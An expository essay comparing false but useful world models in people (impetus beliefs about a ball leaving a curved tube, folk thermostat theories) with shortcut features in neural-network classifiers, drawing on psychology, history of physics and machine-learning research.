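# Cheap but False World Models in Humans and Machines: From Impetus Physics to Shortcut Features

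## What makes a world model cheap, and what makes it false

A world model is an internal description of how some part of the world works, which people, animals and machines use to predict, explain and act. A false world model can still be useful, because the cases where it fails may be rare. Psychologists study such errors in intuitive physics, the untaught expectations people have about how objects move and interact. Machine-learning researchers study what look like similar errors in neural networks, which are programs with many adjustable numbers (parameters) that training tunes to make the outputs fit a set of examples.

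In one example from psychology, a ball shoots through a curved tube lying flat on a table. Many people expect the ball to keep curving after it leaves the tube, at least for a while, but it goes straight. One explanation is that they hold an impetus theory, the false belief that a moving object carries an internal force that keeps it going and gradually fades. Under this theory, the tube gives the ball a curving impetus, so the ball should keep curving until the impetus runs out.

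The machine example is an image classifier, a network that assigns labels to pictures. Most photographs of cows have grass in them, so a classifier that answers "cow" whenever it detects grass will be right about most of those photographs but wrong about a cow on a beach. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows a commercial tagging service recognising a cow on an Alpine pasture but not cows by the sea. These pictures are an illustration and don't establish that the service was using grass (the paper's measurements used pictures of wild animals from motion-triggered cameras). But grass is the obvious candidate, and *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the case as an example of a classifier relying on it.

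### A model that can be wrong

The idea of a world model predates AI. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and uses them to anticipate events. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes a world model in current AI research as a compact representation of an environment together with predictions of how the environment will change, including in response to an agent's actions.

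Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer something more exact. Their illustration is a robot vacuum cleaner. Write *w* for the state of the real living room. A camera turns *w* into an image, α(*w*), and the early stages of the robot's network turn the image into internal activity, *f*₁(α(*w*)). The network contains a world model if some simple function *g* can read off from that activity a simplified description of the room, such as the robot's position on a floor plan, and if the result matches the description φ(*w*) of the room itself:

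φ(*w*) = *g*(*f*₁(α(*w*)))

Both φ and *g* have to be simple. If *g* is complicated enough, the analyst will credit the network with computation that *g* performs. Good performance is also not enough to count as having a world model. A program could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe from a stored table of move sequences, and Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game.

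Taken strictly, the equation rules out a false world model because it must hold for every state of the room. Li and colleagues allow for approximation, but a model that is slightly wrong everywhere differs from the belief about the tube. To describe the tube and cow examples, we need an equation that holds, or nearly holds, across the states a learner usually meets and fails outside them. Let φ(*w*) be the answer to whether scene *w* contains a cow, and suppose that the quantity inside the network actually tracks grass. The two agree on pastures but not on a beach, and the pasture photographs would not have revealed the difference.

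A rule leading from grass to "cow" may be too simple to count as a model of anything. The comparison with people still works as long as the rule and the human belief both predict correctly in familiar situations, for a reason that does not hold in unfamiliar ones.

### Features, shortcuts and selection

A feature is any property of the input that a learner can use. A core feature still predicts the right answer when circumstances change. A spurious feature accompanies the right answer in the training data but isn't part of what makes it right. *DDB* (2025) gives the example of identifying blond people in a collection of celebrity photographs. Hair colour is the core feature, and long hair is a spurious one because most of the blond people in the collection are women with long hair. A spurious feature need not predict the training labels better than the core feature does. In the standard case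 described in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025), core features predict all the training labels and spurious features predict only most of them. A learner could use the exceptions, such as a short-haired blond man, to tell the two kinds of feature apart.

In statistics, "spurious" has a stricter sense. It means non-causal: two quantities go together by chance or because some third thing drives both. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) shows that machine-learning researchers rarely use the word this way. In the 287 papers it examined, researchers most often called a correlation spurious because it failed to generalise to new data (126 papers), or because it seemed irrelevant to the task, harmful, or unlike what a human would use. Only 12 papers used a causal definition.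 A non-causal correlation can still be useful for prediction. The phase of the moon drives both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night, so someone might predict tides reasonably well from brightness, even though brightness does not cause tides. For a false world model, the important question is whether the correlation will hold in the cases that come next. The answer depends on the range of cases, since no correlation survives every imaginable change, and Bell and Wang fairly complain that researchers rarely say which range they have in mind.

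A distribution shift is a change between the cases a learner was trained on and the cases it meets later. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on familiar cases by using spurious features and fails when those features no longer match the answer. Geirhos and colleagues give a toy example. Suppose a set of pictures always shows stars in the top right or bottom left corner and moons in the other two, and the moons are smaller. Three rules sort the pictures correctly: go by shape, go by location, or count the white pixels. All three also work on new pictures of the same kind, so exposing a shortcut requires moving the stars or changing their size. An overfitted learner, by contrast, relies on accidents of its particular training examples and fails on new ones, even ones of the same kind.

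Since the data fit all three rules, the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to extend limited data in one way and not another, determines which rule it learns. In a neural network, this bias depends on the architecture, the choice of training examples, the measure of error and the procedure that reduces the error. Some architectures, for instance, make it hard for a network to use location at all.

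Selection pressure is any process that keeps what performs better. Natural selection is one. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, is another: it nudges the parameters step by step in whatever direction reduces the error. Competition between firms and the copying of successful neighbours count too. It may seem loose to put all this under one word, but Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, shows that natural selection, gradient descent and the Bayesian updating of beliefs share a mathematical form:

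Δθ = **M f** + **b** + ξ

Here θ lists the average traits of a population, or the parameters of a single network, and Δθ is the change in one step. The force **f** is typically the slope of performance, or how much performance would improve with a small change in each trait. The matrix **M** rescales the step; in natural selection it describes how the traits vary and covary in the population. The term **b** gathers changes from other sources, such as the momentum that some training methods add, and ξ is noise that averages to zero. Frank presents the equation as a way of dividing change into parts. It is not an empirical hypothesis, so we can't deduce from it that selection ends up in any particular place. Extending it to firms and neighbours also goes beyond Frank's own cases, though the underlying algebra needs only variants that become more or less common. The equation has no term for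 truth, so selection favours an accurate model only through **f**, when accuracy improves performance, and only where **M** allows movement. If a population has no variation in some direction, selection cannot move it that way, however much it would gain.

### Four meanings of "cheap"

Grass is a cheap cue for recognizing cows. A model can be cheap in four senses. It may need little data, because a few examples are enough to distinguish it from the alternatives. It may need little computation to use once it has been learned. It may have a short description, which can be written in a few bits. Or the learning process may reach it easily from its starting point.

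Description length is the sense that researchers have made most precise. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a learner as someone who has to transmit the labels of *N* training examples in as few bits as possible, and who must transmit the model used to encode them as well. Leaving out a term that is the same for every model, the expected cost of a model *p* is

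*L*(*p*) + *N* · *D*(*p*)

where *L*(*p*) is the number of bits it takes to write the model down and *D*(*p*) is the average number of bits per example that the learner wastes by using the model's probabilities in place of the true ones. Some invented figures will help. Say the grass rule takes 100 bits to write down and wastes 0.5 bits per picture, while a rule that goes by the shape of the animal takes 1,100 bits and wastes 0.1. With 1,000 pictures the grass rule costs 600 bits in all and the shape rule 1,200. At 2,500 pictures they draw level, at 1,350. With 10,000 pictures the grass rule costs 5,100 bits and the shape rule only 2,100. So which model is cheaper overall depends on how much data there is. It also depends on who is learning, because *L* is a length in the learner's own code, and a learner that starts out with the right concepts can write the right model briefly.

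The shorter model can also be the reliable one. Marty and colleagues also describe a case where the reliable rule is fairly short and a longer rule does better on the training data by picking up signs of which environment each picture comes from. In that case, preferring shorter rules protects the learner, but adding more data of the same kind removes the protection.

A rule can be very cheap in some of the four senses and not at all cheap in another. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) analyses a puzzle in which each example is a random string of *n* zeros and ones. The label depends on only *k* of the positions: it is "odd" if those positions hold an odd number of ones, and "even" otherwise. The learner has to find out which positions matter. If *n* is 50 and *k* is 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions, so specifying the right one takes about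 15 bits. Applying the rule requires looking at only three digits. The number of examples needed to learn it grows, in principle, like *k* log *n*, which here means a couple of dozen at most if the labels are free of errors. The rule is therefore very cheap in three of the four senses.

Yet gradient descent has great trouble finding this solution. Until a guess has all three positions right, it predicts the label no better than a coin toss, even if it has two of them right. Barak and colleagues explain that with a constant level of noise, the number of steps gradient descent needs grows roughly like *n*^*k*, where *n* is the number of positions and *k* is the number that matter, whatever the network's architecture. For fifty positions, *n*^*k* is 125,000 when three matter and 6.25 million when four do. Without noise, a standard method for solving systems of linear equations finds the answer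 quickly, so the difficulty comes from how gradient descent searches, and another learner might search differently.

The two opening examples may not be cheap in the same sense. Grass is plausibly cheap in every sense, because it can be recognised by colour and texture and fills half the picture. The impetus rule, "Things keep going as they were going until the push wears off", is no shorter than Newton's law and no easier to apply. Its advantage, if it has one, is probably that ordinary experience leads to it. Almost everything that people push slows down and stops, and it is easy to overlook the friction that stops it.

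### Simplifications, bad inputs and false models

Newton's first law holds that a body stays at rest, or keeps moving in a straight line at constant speed, except insofar as forces acting on it make it change. Textbooks often restate this as a law about bodies with no forces on them. Hoek (2021) argues in *Forced Changes Only* that Newton meant something stronger, that every change in any body's motion is due to forces, even when several forces already act on the body. Newton's example of a spinning top supports this reading, since forces do act on the top's parts, which go round because they hold one another back from flying off.

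The stronger version is more useful for the tube, since the ball on the table is never free of forces. While the ball is inside the tube, the wall pushes it sideways, toward the inside of the bend, and that push turns its path. The push ends at the mouth of the tube. Gravity still pulls the ball down, but the table holds it up. Friction and air resistance act backward along the line of travel, so they slow the ball without turning it. With no sideways force left, the ball leaves in a straight line, in the direction it was moving at the mouth. On Hoek's reading, the law expressly excludes a fading impetus as a cause of changes in motion.

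But Newtonian mechanics is not exactly true either. By Einstein's theory of relativity, the momentum of a body moving at speed *v* exceeds the Newtonian value by a factor of 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²), where *c* is the speed of light. For an airliner the difference is less than one part in a trillion. At half the speed of light the Newtonian figure is about 13 per cent too low. If being inexact were enough to make a model false in the relevant sense, Newton and the impetus theorist would be in the same boat, and clearly they aren't. Newtonian mechanics at low speeds is a correct simplification: it leaves out detail but gives right answers within a stated range and tolerance. The answers have to include answers about interventions, that is, about what would happen if someone doubled the mass, or cut the tube short, or oiled the table. (How to test for this formally is a question of its own.)

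A sound model can also give wrong answers because its inputs are poor. Someone who knows that the ball will go straight after it leaves the tube may still predict the wrong path because they misjudged its direction at the exit. A better look would fix that error, but it wouldn't help someone who thinks the ball will curve. Even if given the ball's exact position, speed and direction, that person would still predict a curved path. Similarly, a sharper photograph of a cow on a beach wouldn't help a classifier that relies on the background to recognize cows.

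The remaining kind of false model is hard to notice because it fits familiar cases. Impetus gives the right answer for a box someone shoves across a floor, and a classifier that relies on grass correctly labels nearly every cow in a typical photo set. Both fail under intervention. Without friction, the box does not stop when the impetus model predicts, and the classifier still labels a meadow "cow" after the cow has been removed.

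It is often unclear which of these descriptions fits a given error, and researchers disagree. Some psychologists think the curving path comes from a theory of motion that people hold much as medieval philosophers held theirs. Others think people have fragments of knowledge rather than a theory, and use different fragments for different questions. Still others think people apply roughly Newtonian physics to uncertain inputs. For machines, the leading suggestion is that a learner uses the easiest predictive feature, which leaves open what "easiest" means.

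People also disagree about whether selection removes such errors. One view is that selection favors useful models, so a useful but false one can last indefinitely. The opposing view is that a learner facing enough different demands cannot rely on false models, because each new demand is another chance for them to fail. The answer depends partly on what the errors are. If people's model of physics is sound and only their inputs are poor, there is no false model for teaching to remove. If their knowledge is in fragments, correcting one may leave the rest unchanged. And if a classifier is trained only on images of cows on grass, its reliance on grass produces no errors for training to correct.

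## The view that people hold a false theory of motion

In 1980 the psychologists Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green argued that people who expect the ball to keep curving are applying a theory of motion. McCloskey later described people's theories as "different forms of the same basic theory", which he thought was remarkably like one that scholars held from the fourteenth to the sixteenth century.

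The word "theory" needs some defence, since hardly anyone could write theirs down. *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (Kempton, 1986), an anthropologist's study of thermostats, describes folk theories as everyday explanations that people pick up from experience or from one another rather than through formal study. They count as theories because they use abstractions that cover many similar situations, and because people predict and act by them.

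By that standard, people who hold a false theory of motion should do more than get the tube problem wrong. Different people should make the same mistake, and someone who makes it about a tube should make a related one about a ball on a string. When asked why, they should give an explanation that covers both. Someone who simply knew nothing about motion would have no reason to do any of this.

### The problem that impetus solved

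Aristotle held that whatever moves has something moving it, and that the mover must touch what it moves. These principles made a flying arrow hard to explain, because only air touches it once it has left the bowstring. The air must therefore keep the arrow moving, and Aristotle discussed two ways it might. In one, the air that the arrow displaces rushes round behind it and pushes. In the other, the bowstring sets the nearby air moving along with the arrow, and each portion of air passes on to the next the power to move things. *Renaissance Concept of Impetus* notes that later readers saw an impressed force already present in this second account, though in the air rather than the arrow.

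John Philoponus, a philosopher in sixth-century Alexandria, proposed that the thrower or the bow gives a projectile a force of its own, which runs out during the flight, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Philoponus*. On this view, the air only resists the motion, and we can imagine motion through a void, which Aristotle had thought impossible.

Eight centuries later the Paris philosopher Jean Buridan called the force "impetus" and defended it with observations that anyone could check. His argument, in the English translation *John Buridan and the Theory of Impetus*, starts with a smith's wheel. The wheel keeps turning after the hand lets go, but it stays in place, so it leaves no gap behind it for air to fill. It still turns when a cloth screens it from the surrounding air. A lance with a point at both ends flies as fast as one with a blunt back, though air could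 hardly push on a point. When haulers stop pulling a ship, it keeps gliding for a long time, and a sailor on deck feels wind only from the front. If moving air carried projectiles along, we could throw a feather farther than a stone, but we can't.

Buridan concluded that a mover impresses an impetus on a body in the direction of the motion, "either up or down, or laterally, or circularly". The faster the motion, the stronger the impetus, and a body with more matter can take up more of it, which is why iron flies farther than wood of the same size. Air resistance and the body's weight reduce the impetus until the weight overcomes it and the body falls. Buridan used the same idea to explain why a long-jumper takes a run-up and why a bell keeps swinging after the ringer lets go. He also argued that falling stones speed up because the fall itself adds impetus, which then acts together with the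 weight.

This was a good theory. It covered more cases than Aristotle's with fewer awkward assumptions about air. Philoponus's force ran out by itself, whereas Buridan's impetus lasts until something opposes it. Buridan tentatively suggested that God set the heavenly spheres turning at the creation and that they have turned ever since because nothing resists them. Impetus also grows with speed and with matter, which makes it close to what physicists now call momentum.

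Impetus theory still differs from Newton's physics in two ways. First, impetus causes a body to keep moving, whereas in Newton's physics steady motion needs no cause. Second, impetus can be circular. Buridan held that a spinning wheel has an impetus to go round, while Newton held that the parts of a spinning top keep pulling one another away from straight paths. A curved tube would have to give the ball a circular impetus.

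### The tube, the string and the coin

McCloskey, Caramazza and Green asked 47 students to draw on diagrams how a ball would move once nothing was making it curve. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics*, a newspaper report from that year, 15 of the students had never taken physics, 22 had taken one high school course and 10 had taken at least one college course. The ball's path was drawn as a curve by 33 per cent of students when it came out of a C-shaped tube, 51 per cent when it came out of a spiral tube, and 30 per cent when it was whirling on a string that broke.

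With so few students, each of these percentages could easily be off by 13 or 14 points, but later experiments had similar results. Jennings and Davies (2017), in *The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief*, put the average across several earlier studies at about 36 per cent, and at 49 per cent for people without physics training. So a large minority of people hold the "shared" theory, including perhaps half of those who have never studied physics. Most of the students in 1980 drew a straight path for the C-shaped tube and for the string.

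On the theory view, students drew more curved paths for the spiral because they believed a ball that has gone round several times has had longer to pick up a curving impetus. But people also tend to continue a spiral when they see one drawn, which would add curves whatever the students believed about motion.

Better evidence for a theory comes from comparing each student's answers and asking for reasons. Dye (2013), reviewing the experiment in *Curvilinear Impetus Bias*, notes that students who drew a curve for one problem tended to draw one for the other. In interviews, some explained that the tube or the string gave the ball a "momentum" that made it curve and would eventually die away. A curved line alone might be a drawing mistake, but this is an explanation that covers both problems and includes the fading of the momentum. The students used a word from Newtonian physics for something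 that does not exist in Newtonian physics. The researchers warned that a course that ignores what students already believe may teach them only new words for those beliefs.

The physics educator John Clement found a similar idea in a problem about straight-line motion. He asked university students in introductory mechanics to draw the forces on a coin tossed straight up, while it was still rising. Apart from a little air resistance, the only force on the coin is gravity, which points down. Many students added an arrow pointing up, and some explained it as the "force of the throw" or the force from the hand, though the hand was no longer touching the coin (recounted in Robertson, Goodhew and colleagues, 2021, *Impetus-Like Reasoning as Continuous with Newtonian Physics*). Clement took the arrow as a sign that students believed continuing motion needs a continuing force in the same direction.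 In this view, the coin behaves like Buridan's stone. The throw puts a force into it, and it rises until gravity overcomes that force.

Clement found the upward arrow in 75 per cent of drawings, even though the students had already been taught about force. That figure may not hold for students today. In *Impetus-Force-Like Drawings May Be Less Common Than You Think*, Robertson, Goodhew and Heron (2022) gave students at six American universities slightly reworded versions of the coin and tube problems and of a third problem about a pendulum. They collected 644 answers to the coin problem and 214 to the tube problem. On all three problems, impetus-like answers were less common than in the original studies, and their frequency varied a good deal between groups of students. In the original pendulum study, 63 per cent of students drew a force pushing the ball along its path at the lowest point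 of the swing. In the new study, only 14.5 per cent drew any horizontal force there, even counting arrows that pointed backward.

All of these students had recently studied forces in courses that drew on research into student errors, so better teaching may explain the drop. This is uncertain because nobody knows how they would have answered before the courses. Some students still seem to think in terms of impetus, since about three quarters of those who drew the extra arrow labelled it in a way that fits that theory. But the repeat undermines the impression, common among physics teachers, that nearly everyone arrives with this theory and keeps it.

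Researchers also disagree about how far the theory is from Newton's. McCloskey and his colleagues wrote of "laws of motion" that are at odds with physics, and according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, educators influenced by this work came to see their main task as finding such notions and replacing them. The 2021 paper by Robertson's group proposes that teachers build on them instead. Among 577 students who answered the pendulum problem, some wrote that a force was keeping the ball moving. Others thought a force had started the ball but no longer acted on it, and still others that the ball went on because it was already moving. These answers can be arranged in a sequence that goes by small steps from impetus to Newton. The researchers built the sequence from different students' answers, so it does not show that any one student moves through it. The history of physics gives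 their proposal some support, since Buridan's version of impetus is already closer to Newton's theory than Philoponus's was.

### Children who get worse before they get better

Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986), in *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, asked children aged 4 to 12 and college students to draw the path of a ball leaving a curved tube. Preschoolers and kindergartners did as well as the college students, while school-age children made more errors than either group. If people predicted a curved path merely because they hadn't learned enough, the youngest children should have done worst and performance should have improved with age.

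Kaiser and her colleagues concluded that the older children were building theories of motion that included some wrong principles. A similar pattern is well known in language learning. Many small children say "went" correctly, then start saying "goed" once they have noticed the rule that past tenses end in "-ed", and later go back to "went".

In a second study, neither the ease of drawing straight lines nor a habit of answering every such question the same way seemed to explain the four-year-olds' correct answers. Even so, a four-year-old can answer correctly without understanding inertia, the tendency of a moving body to keep its speed and direction. A child who doesn't expect tubes to give balls a curving push has no reason to draw a curve.

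Experiments with a different kind of motion make it unlikely that the youngest children understood inertia in general. Kim and Spelke (1999), in *Perception and understanding of effects of gravity and inertia on object motion*, studied what infants and children expect of a ball that rolls off the edge of a surface. Such a ball keeps moving forward as it falls, so its path is a parabola. Children saw this motion and two impossible ones, in which the ball either continued straight through the air, as if there were no gravity, or dropped straight down from the edge, as if it had no inertia. When they could see the whole motion, they became sensitive to violations of inertia sometime between seven months and two years, and to violations of gravity only after three. When they had to predict where an unseen ball would end up, they instead allowed for gravity first, by the age of two, and began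 to allow for inertia only at five or six.

So children start to make predictions consistent with inertia in one situation at about the age when they start to get the tube problem wrong. A single theory of motion that goes from absent to false to true would not produce both results. Kim and Spelke concluded that knowledge of motion grows piecemeal. Kaiser's result is compatible with this if school-age children form a narrow theory about what tubes and strings do to balls, but that theory would be less like Buridan's, which covered stones, bells and the heavens.

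### Where the belief could come from

Nobody teaches children impetus theory, and few of the students who drew curves could have read Buridan. If people in different centuries arrive at similar ideas, something in ordinary experience probably leads them there. *Grounding Naïve Physics* (2014) proposes that many such errors are generalisations of things people really perceive, applied under the wrong conditions.

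Friction probably explains why people believe that impetus fades. Hubbard (2022) describes a belief that impetus begins to fade as soon as an object receives it, and an object pushed across a carpet appears to behave this way. Hubbard also notes a disagreement over whether the belief is an implicit theory or only a rule of thumb for making judgements. Friction alone could support the rule-of-thumb view, because someone who has noticed that moving things slow down can predict that a pushed box will stop without supposing that anything inside it ran out.

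But friction does not explain the curve. A ball rolling across a floor slows down in a more or less straight line, and people have seen this thousands of times. The psychologist Michael McBeath and his students looked for something that does curve, and suggested living bodies. They drew a chalk spiral on the ground at Arizona State University and asked people to run out of it as fast as they could, toward a curved finish line eight feet from the exit. On average, the runners kept curving after they left the spiral. Children aged two to five did the same in a smaller version. This is consistent with Newton's laws, because runners, unlike balls, can push sideways against the ground with their feet.

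On this hypothesis, people have a correct expectation about runners and wrongly extend it to balls. When the group asked college students about both, the students expected a ball and a person to curve to the same degree, whichever question came first. Dye then asked physics teachers the same questions. They knew that the ball would go straight, but they wrongly expected the person to go straight too. The students and the teachers apparently each used one rule for everything that moves.

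Dye also tested whether animals in general curve, by letting rats run out of a spiral maze. The rats did not curve as people do, but faults in the maze make this result uncertain. If the result holds, the students' belief would have to come from human movement in particular. This is possible, since people often watch other people move and feel their own bodies turn. The larger problem is that the students' answers fit the impetus theory equally well. Anyone who thinks a curved path gives a curving impetus to whatever follows it will also predict the same curve for a ball and a runner. Separating the two explanations would require finding people who have seen less of this kind of running, or showing that a person's belief about balls changes when their belief about runners does.

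Dye attributes another proposal to the psychologist Peter White. When people push, twist or swing an object, it usually takes on some of the motion of their hand. They may come to expect that causes pass their properties on to their effects, and so that a curved tube passes on its curve. This would explain the bend without appealing to runners, but Dye points out that White had not tested it against the alternatives.

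### Thermostats and eyes

If people build such theories from everyday experience, they should have them about other things too. Kempton chose the home thermostat because many people adjust one every day but hardly anyone studies it at school. In the simple heating systems Kempton considered, the thermostat is a switch that turns the furnace on when the room is colder than the setting and off when the room is warm enough. The furnace heats at only one rate, so turning the dial far up makes it run longer but does not bring the room to a normal temperature any sooner. Kempton calls this account the feedback theory. In the rival "valve" theory, the dial controls how much heat flows, as a tap controls water.

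Kempton's clearest case was Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties, who compared the thermostat dial to a car's accelerator because he thought that turning it further made more heat come out. To keep the house at a steady temperature, he thought, you find the setting where the heat coming in equals the heat leaking away. He said that electric mixers and taps worked the same way but light switches did not. At his parents' house he had heard the furnace turning itself on and off at night. He explained this by supposing that some heating systems were more sophisticated, much as scientists do when they protect a theory from an awkward observation.

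Seven months later Bill told Kempton that he had thought of the self-regulating kind only because the questions forced him to, and that he had since forgotten it. This is evidence that the valve theory persists. It also suggests that interviews, including those with the students who drew curved paths, can mislead, because people who have to give a reason may make one up on the spot.

Kempton estimated that between a quarter and a half of Americans use at least part of the valve theory. He based this on thin evidence from detailed interviews with 12 people and two surveys by other researchers. Two of the people interviewed gave the full theory, and at least three gave part of it. In one survey, 62 per cent of residents of 38 houses in Wales said that turning the thermostat right up would warm a cold house faster. In the other, between 24 and 46 per cent of 43 college students would have turned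 the thermostat past the temperature they wanted, depending on what the researchers had asked them first.

The valve theory is wrong about how a thermostat works, but acting on it helps surprisingly often. It implies that people should turn the heating up when the weather gets colder. In many houses this helps because the rooms far from the thermostat get cold in winter, though a perfect thermostat would make it unnecessary. The theory also implies that people who come home to a cold house should set the dial high for a while. Clothes and walls warm up more slowly than air, so, as Kempton explains in a second paper, a person can still feel cold when the thermostat reading is already right. A high setting doesn't bring the air to normal temperature any sooner, but it makes the air warmer for the first half-hour, which makes up for the cold clothes and walls.

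The valve theory is most useful for saving fuel. It makes it obvious that a lower setting burns less, which is true, although the real reason is that a cooler house loses less heat through its walls. The feedback theory doesn't include heat loss unless one adds it. One woman told Kempton that her husband, who held the feedback theory, thought turning the heating down at night saved nothing, because the furnace would have to work so hard to warm the house again in the morning. He understood the thermostat better than someone with the valve theory, but he was wrong about how to save fuel. Kempton worried that converting the public to the feedback theory might increase energy use.

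The theory also has drawbacks. People who think they must balance the heat themselves will keep adjusting the dial, and sometimes they will forget to turn it back down. Automatic recorders in 26 New Jersey townhouses showed that one household changed the setting at least hourly whenever someone was awake, between 61 and 85 degrees Fahrenheit. Kempton took this as a sign that the residents held the valve theory, but he could not interview them and acknowledged that a family quarrel over the temperature would produce a similar record. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* followed radiator settings in 47 flats for a year and found that about a quarter of the households hardly touched the controls, which people could do while believing either theory.

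Beliefs about seeing are a second case outside mechanics. Many ancient Greek thinkers held that we see by means of something that goes out from the eye, and Euclid built a geometry of vision on straight rays running from the eye to the object. Light travels from the object to the eye, but the lines are the same in both directions, so someone who believes in outgoing rays can still work out correctly which objects will hide others, how large a distant tower will look, or where to stand to see a friend in a mirror. The belief makes it hard to explain why people can't see in the dark, since rays from the eye should work as well there as in daylight.

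Many American college students have shared the Greek belief that something leaves the eye when we see, according to studies that the psychologist Gerald Winer and colleagues reviewed in 2002. How many agreed depended partly on how the researchers put the question. It isn't obvious what the students would do differently if they changed their minds. Bill used his theory to set the dial, and people who believe in curving impetus use that belief to decide where to look for the ball, but hardly anyone needs a theory of vision to see. The belief about vision may therefore guide very little behaviour, and by Kempton's definition that makes it a weaker example of a folk theory than the valve theory.

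## The view that the errors come from fragments, not a theory

The education researcher Andrea diSessa doubts that students who draw an upward force on a rising coin have a theory of motion. In diSessa's "knowledge in pieces" view, people have hundreds or thousands of small ideas about what normally happens, and a question brings a few of them to mind. diSessa calls these ideas p-prims, short for "phenomenological primitives". They are phenomenological because people pick them up from how events look and feel, and primitive because people don't look for a reason behind them. Someone asked why a trolley stops when they let go of it will probably say that things stop unless something keeps them going, and give no further reason.

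*A History of Conceptual Change Research* (diSessa, 2014) gives another example, the idea that more effort gets more result and more resistance gets less. This idea applies to shoving furniture, and it also makes it easy for students to learn Ohm's law, which says that current rises with voltage and falls with resistance. It would be odd to call the idea false, because it has no stated range and is right in most of the places where people use it. When p-prims lead to a mistake, it is usually because one came to mind in a situation where it doesn't apply. So if diSessa is right, a person can give the impetus answer without having a false model of motion.

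### Two forces on a coin

Students who say an upward force acts on the coin often add that this force fades until it balances gravity at the top, and that gravity then takes over. A student could put this answer together from three p-prims without having any general belief about moving objects.

Suppose a teacher asks what is happening to the coin on its way up. A student might reason that things stop unless something keeps them going, so something must be pushing the coin upward, and the push can only have come from the hand. But the coin is also slowing down. Effects die away, as the sound of a bell does, so the push must be dying away too. Then the coin stops for an instant and comes down. When two influences oppose each other, the stronger one wins, and when they are equal, nothing moves. So the push and gravity must be equal at the top, and gravity must be stronger after that.

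At each step, the student answers a question that the previous step left open. If the teacher had asked about a coin dropped from rest, the same student might have mentioned only gravity, because explaining the fall doesn't require an upward push. A believer in impetus theory would also have an impetus explanation for the dropped coin (Buridan said the fall itself adds impetus), but this student has never thought about it.

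The answer is still wrong. Gravity pulls on the coin as hard at the top of the toss as it does elsewhere, and nothing opposes it. If the forces balanced there, the coin would stay where it was. Like Robertson's group, diSessa still thinks teachers should build on the pieces. For example, the students' sense of a balance at the top is a rough version of the conservation of energy.

This account weakens the argument that people hold a theory because different people make the same mistake. People everywhere push things and watch them stop, so they would also end up with many of the same p-prims. *Unlearning Aristotelian Physics* (diSessa, 1982) shows how alike people's expectations can be. Six sixth-grade pupils near Boston steered an on-screen marker that obeyed Newton's laws. Each "kick" added some speed in the direction the marker was facing. To reach a target up and to the right, most of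 the pupils sent the marker straight up and then kicked it to the right when it drew level. The marker kept its upward motion and went off diagonally. The pupils were dismayed, and many complained that the machine was not working.

The pupils differed a great deal in ability, and diSessa was surprised at how similar their responses were. At that time diSessa even wrote of their "theories". But what they expected was not impetus. Buridan would have predicted that the marker's upward impetus would carry it on past the corner. These pupils expected the old motion to vanish as soon as a new push arrived, while the students who drew curved paths expected a ball to keep a motion that it should have lost. It is hard to get both expectations out of one theory, and easy to get them out of two p-prims. (The pupils had spent weeks with an earlier program in which the marker did go wherever it pointed,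 which may have encouraged them, though adults without that experience nearly all tried the same corner.)

We therefore can't decide the matter from agreement between people. It would help to see whether one person uses the same idea across problems that differ only on the surface.

### Water from a hose

Kaiser, Jonides and Alexander (1986), in *Intuitive reasoning about abstract and familiar physics problems*, laid a clear plastic spiral tube on a table and asked 80 students to draw the path of a ball leaving it. They also asked the students to imagine a hose connected to the tube and draw the path of the water coming out. Fifty-three students correctly drew a straight line for the water, but only 31 did for the ball. Twenty-eight students (35 per cent) were right only about the water, while six were right only about the ball.

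A second experiment, with 81 women, added a rifle with a curved barrel. Of these women, 23 (28 per cent) were right about both the water and the bullet but wrong about the ball. Answering the familiar problems first did not reliably help with the ball in either experiment, but the samples were small. In the first experiment, among students who were right about the water, 58 per cent of those who drew it first were also right about the ball, compared with 37 per cent of those who drew the ball first. A test on 53 people could easily miss a real benefit of that size.

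One student, who had taken two years of high school physics and earned top marks, said that bullets always go straight and that water comes straight out of a garden hose no matter how twisted the hose is. But the student imagined the ball "just following around the tube". Asked why a slow ball should curve more than a fast one, the student suggested gravity, then withdrew that and settled on "inertia, or the energy it has". The student seems to have been looking for an explanation during the conversation, and it is hard to find a theory in these answers.

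Other students defended the difference by saying that water does not acquire a curving momentum the way a solid ball does, or that a bullet goes too fast to acquire it. A defender of the impetus theory can reply that these students do have the theory, with exceptions for liquids and fast objects. Kaiser and colleagues took a position in between, proposing that people first look for a remembered experience that fits the problem and fall back on their general understanding of physics only when they find none. That understanding is often wrong, and it may well be an impetus theory. If this account is right, the hose result shows that people do not always use a general theory, but it does not settle whether they have one.

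### Theories built on the spot

In *Constructing naive theories of motion on the fly* (1994), Nancy Cooke and Sarah Breedin looked for a naive theory in people's written explanations of motion. They gave 60 people four situations: a ball leaving a coiled tube, a ball rolling off a cliff, a ball cut loose from a pendulum, and a rocket in space that fires its engine sideways. Each situation came in three versions, which differed in details such as which way the mouth of the tube pointed on the page. They counted a person as holding a naive theory if that person made the same kind of error in explaining all three versions of at least two situations. Three people met this standard for impetus, and 11 met the same standard for Newtonian explanations. In a second experiment, with 148 people and three of the situations, 30 people gave consistently Newtonian explanations and nobody consistently used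 impetus.

People typically gave a correct explanation for one problem, an impetus explanation for another, and for a third only pointed to something in the picture, such as the curve of the cliff. Cooke and Breedin concluded that people construct their explanations as they answer each problem, from what they happen to know and from cues in the problem. About half of the impetus explanations accompanied a correctly drawn path, which Cooke and Breedin took as evidence that the explanations had little to do with how well people predict.

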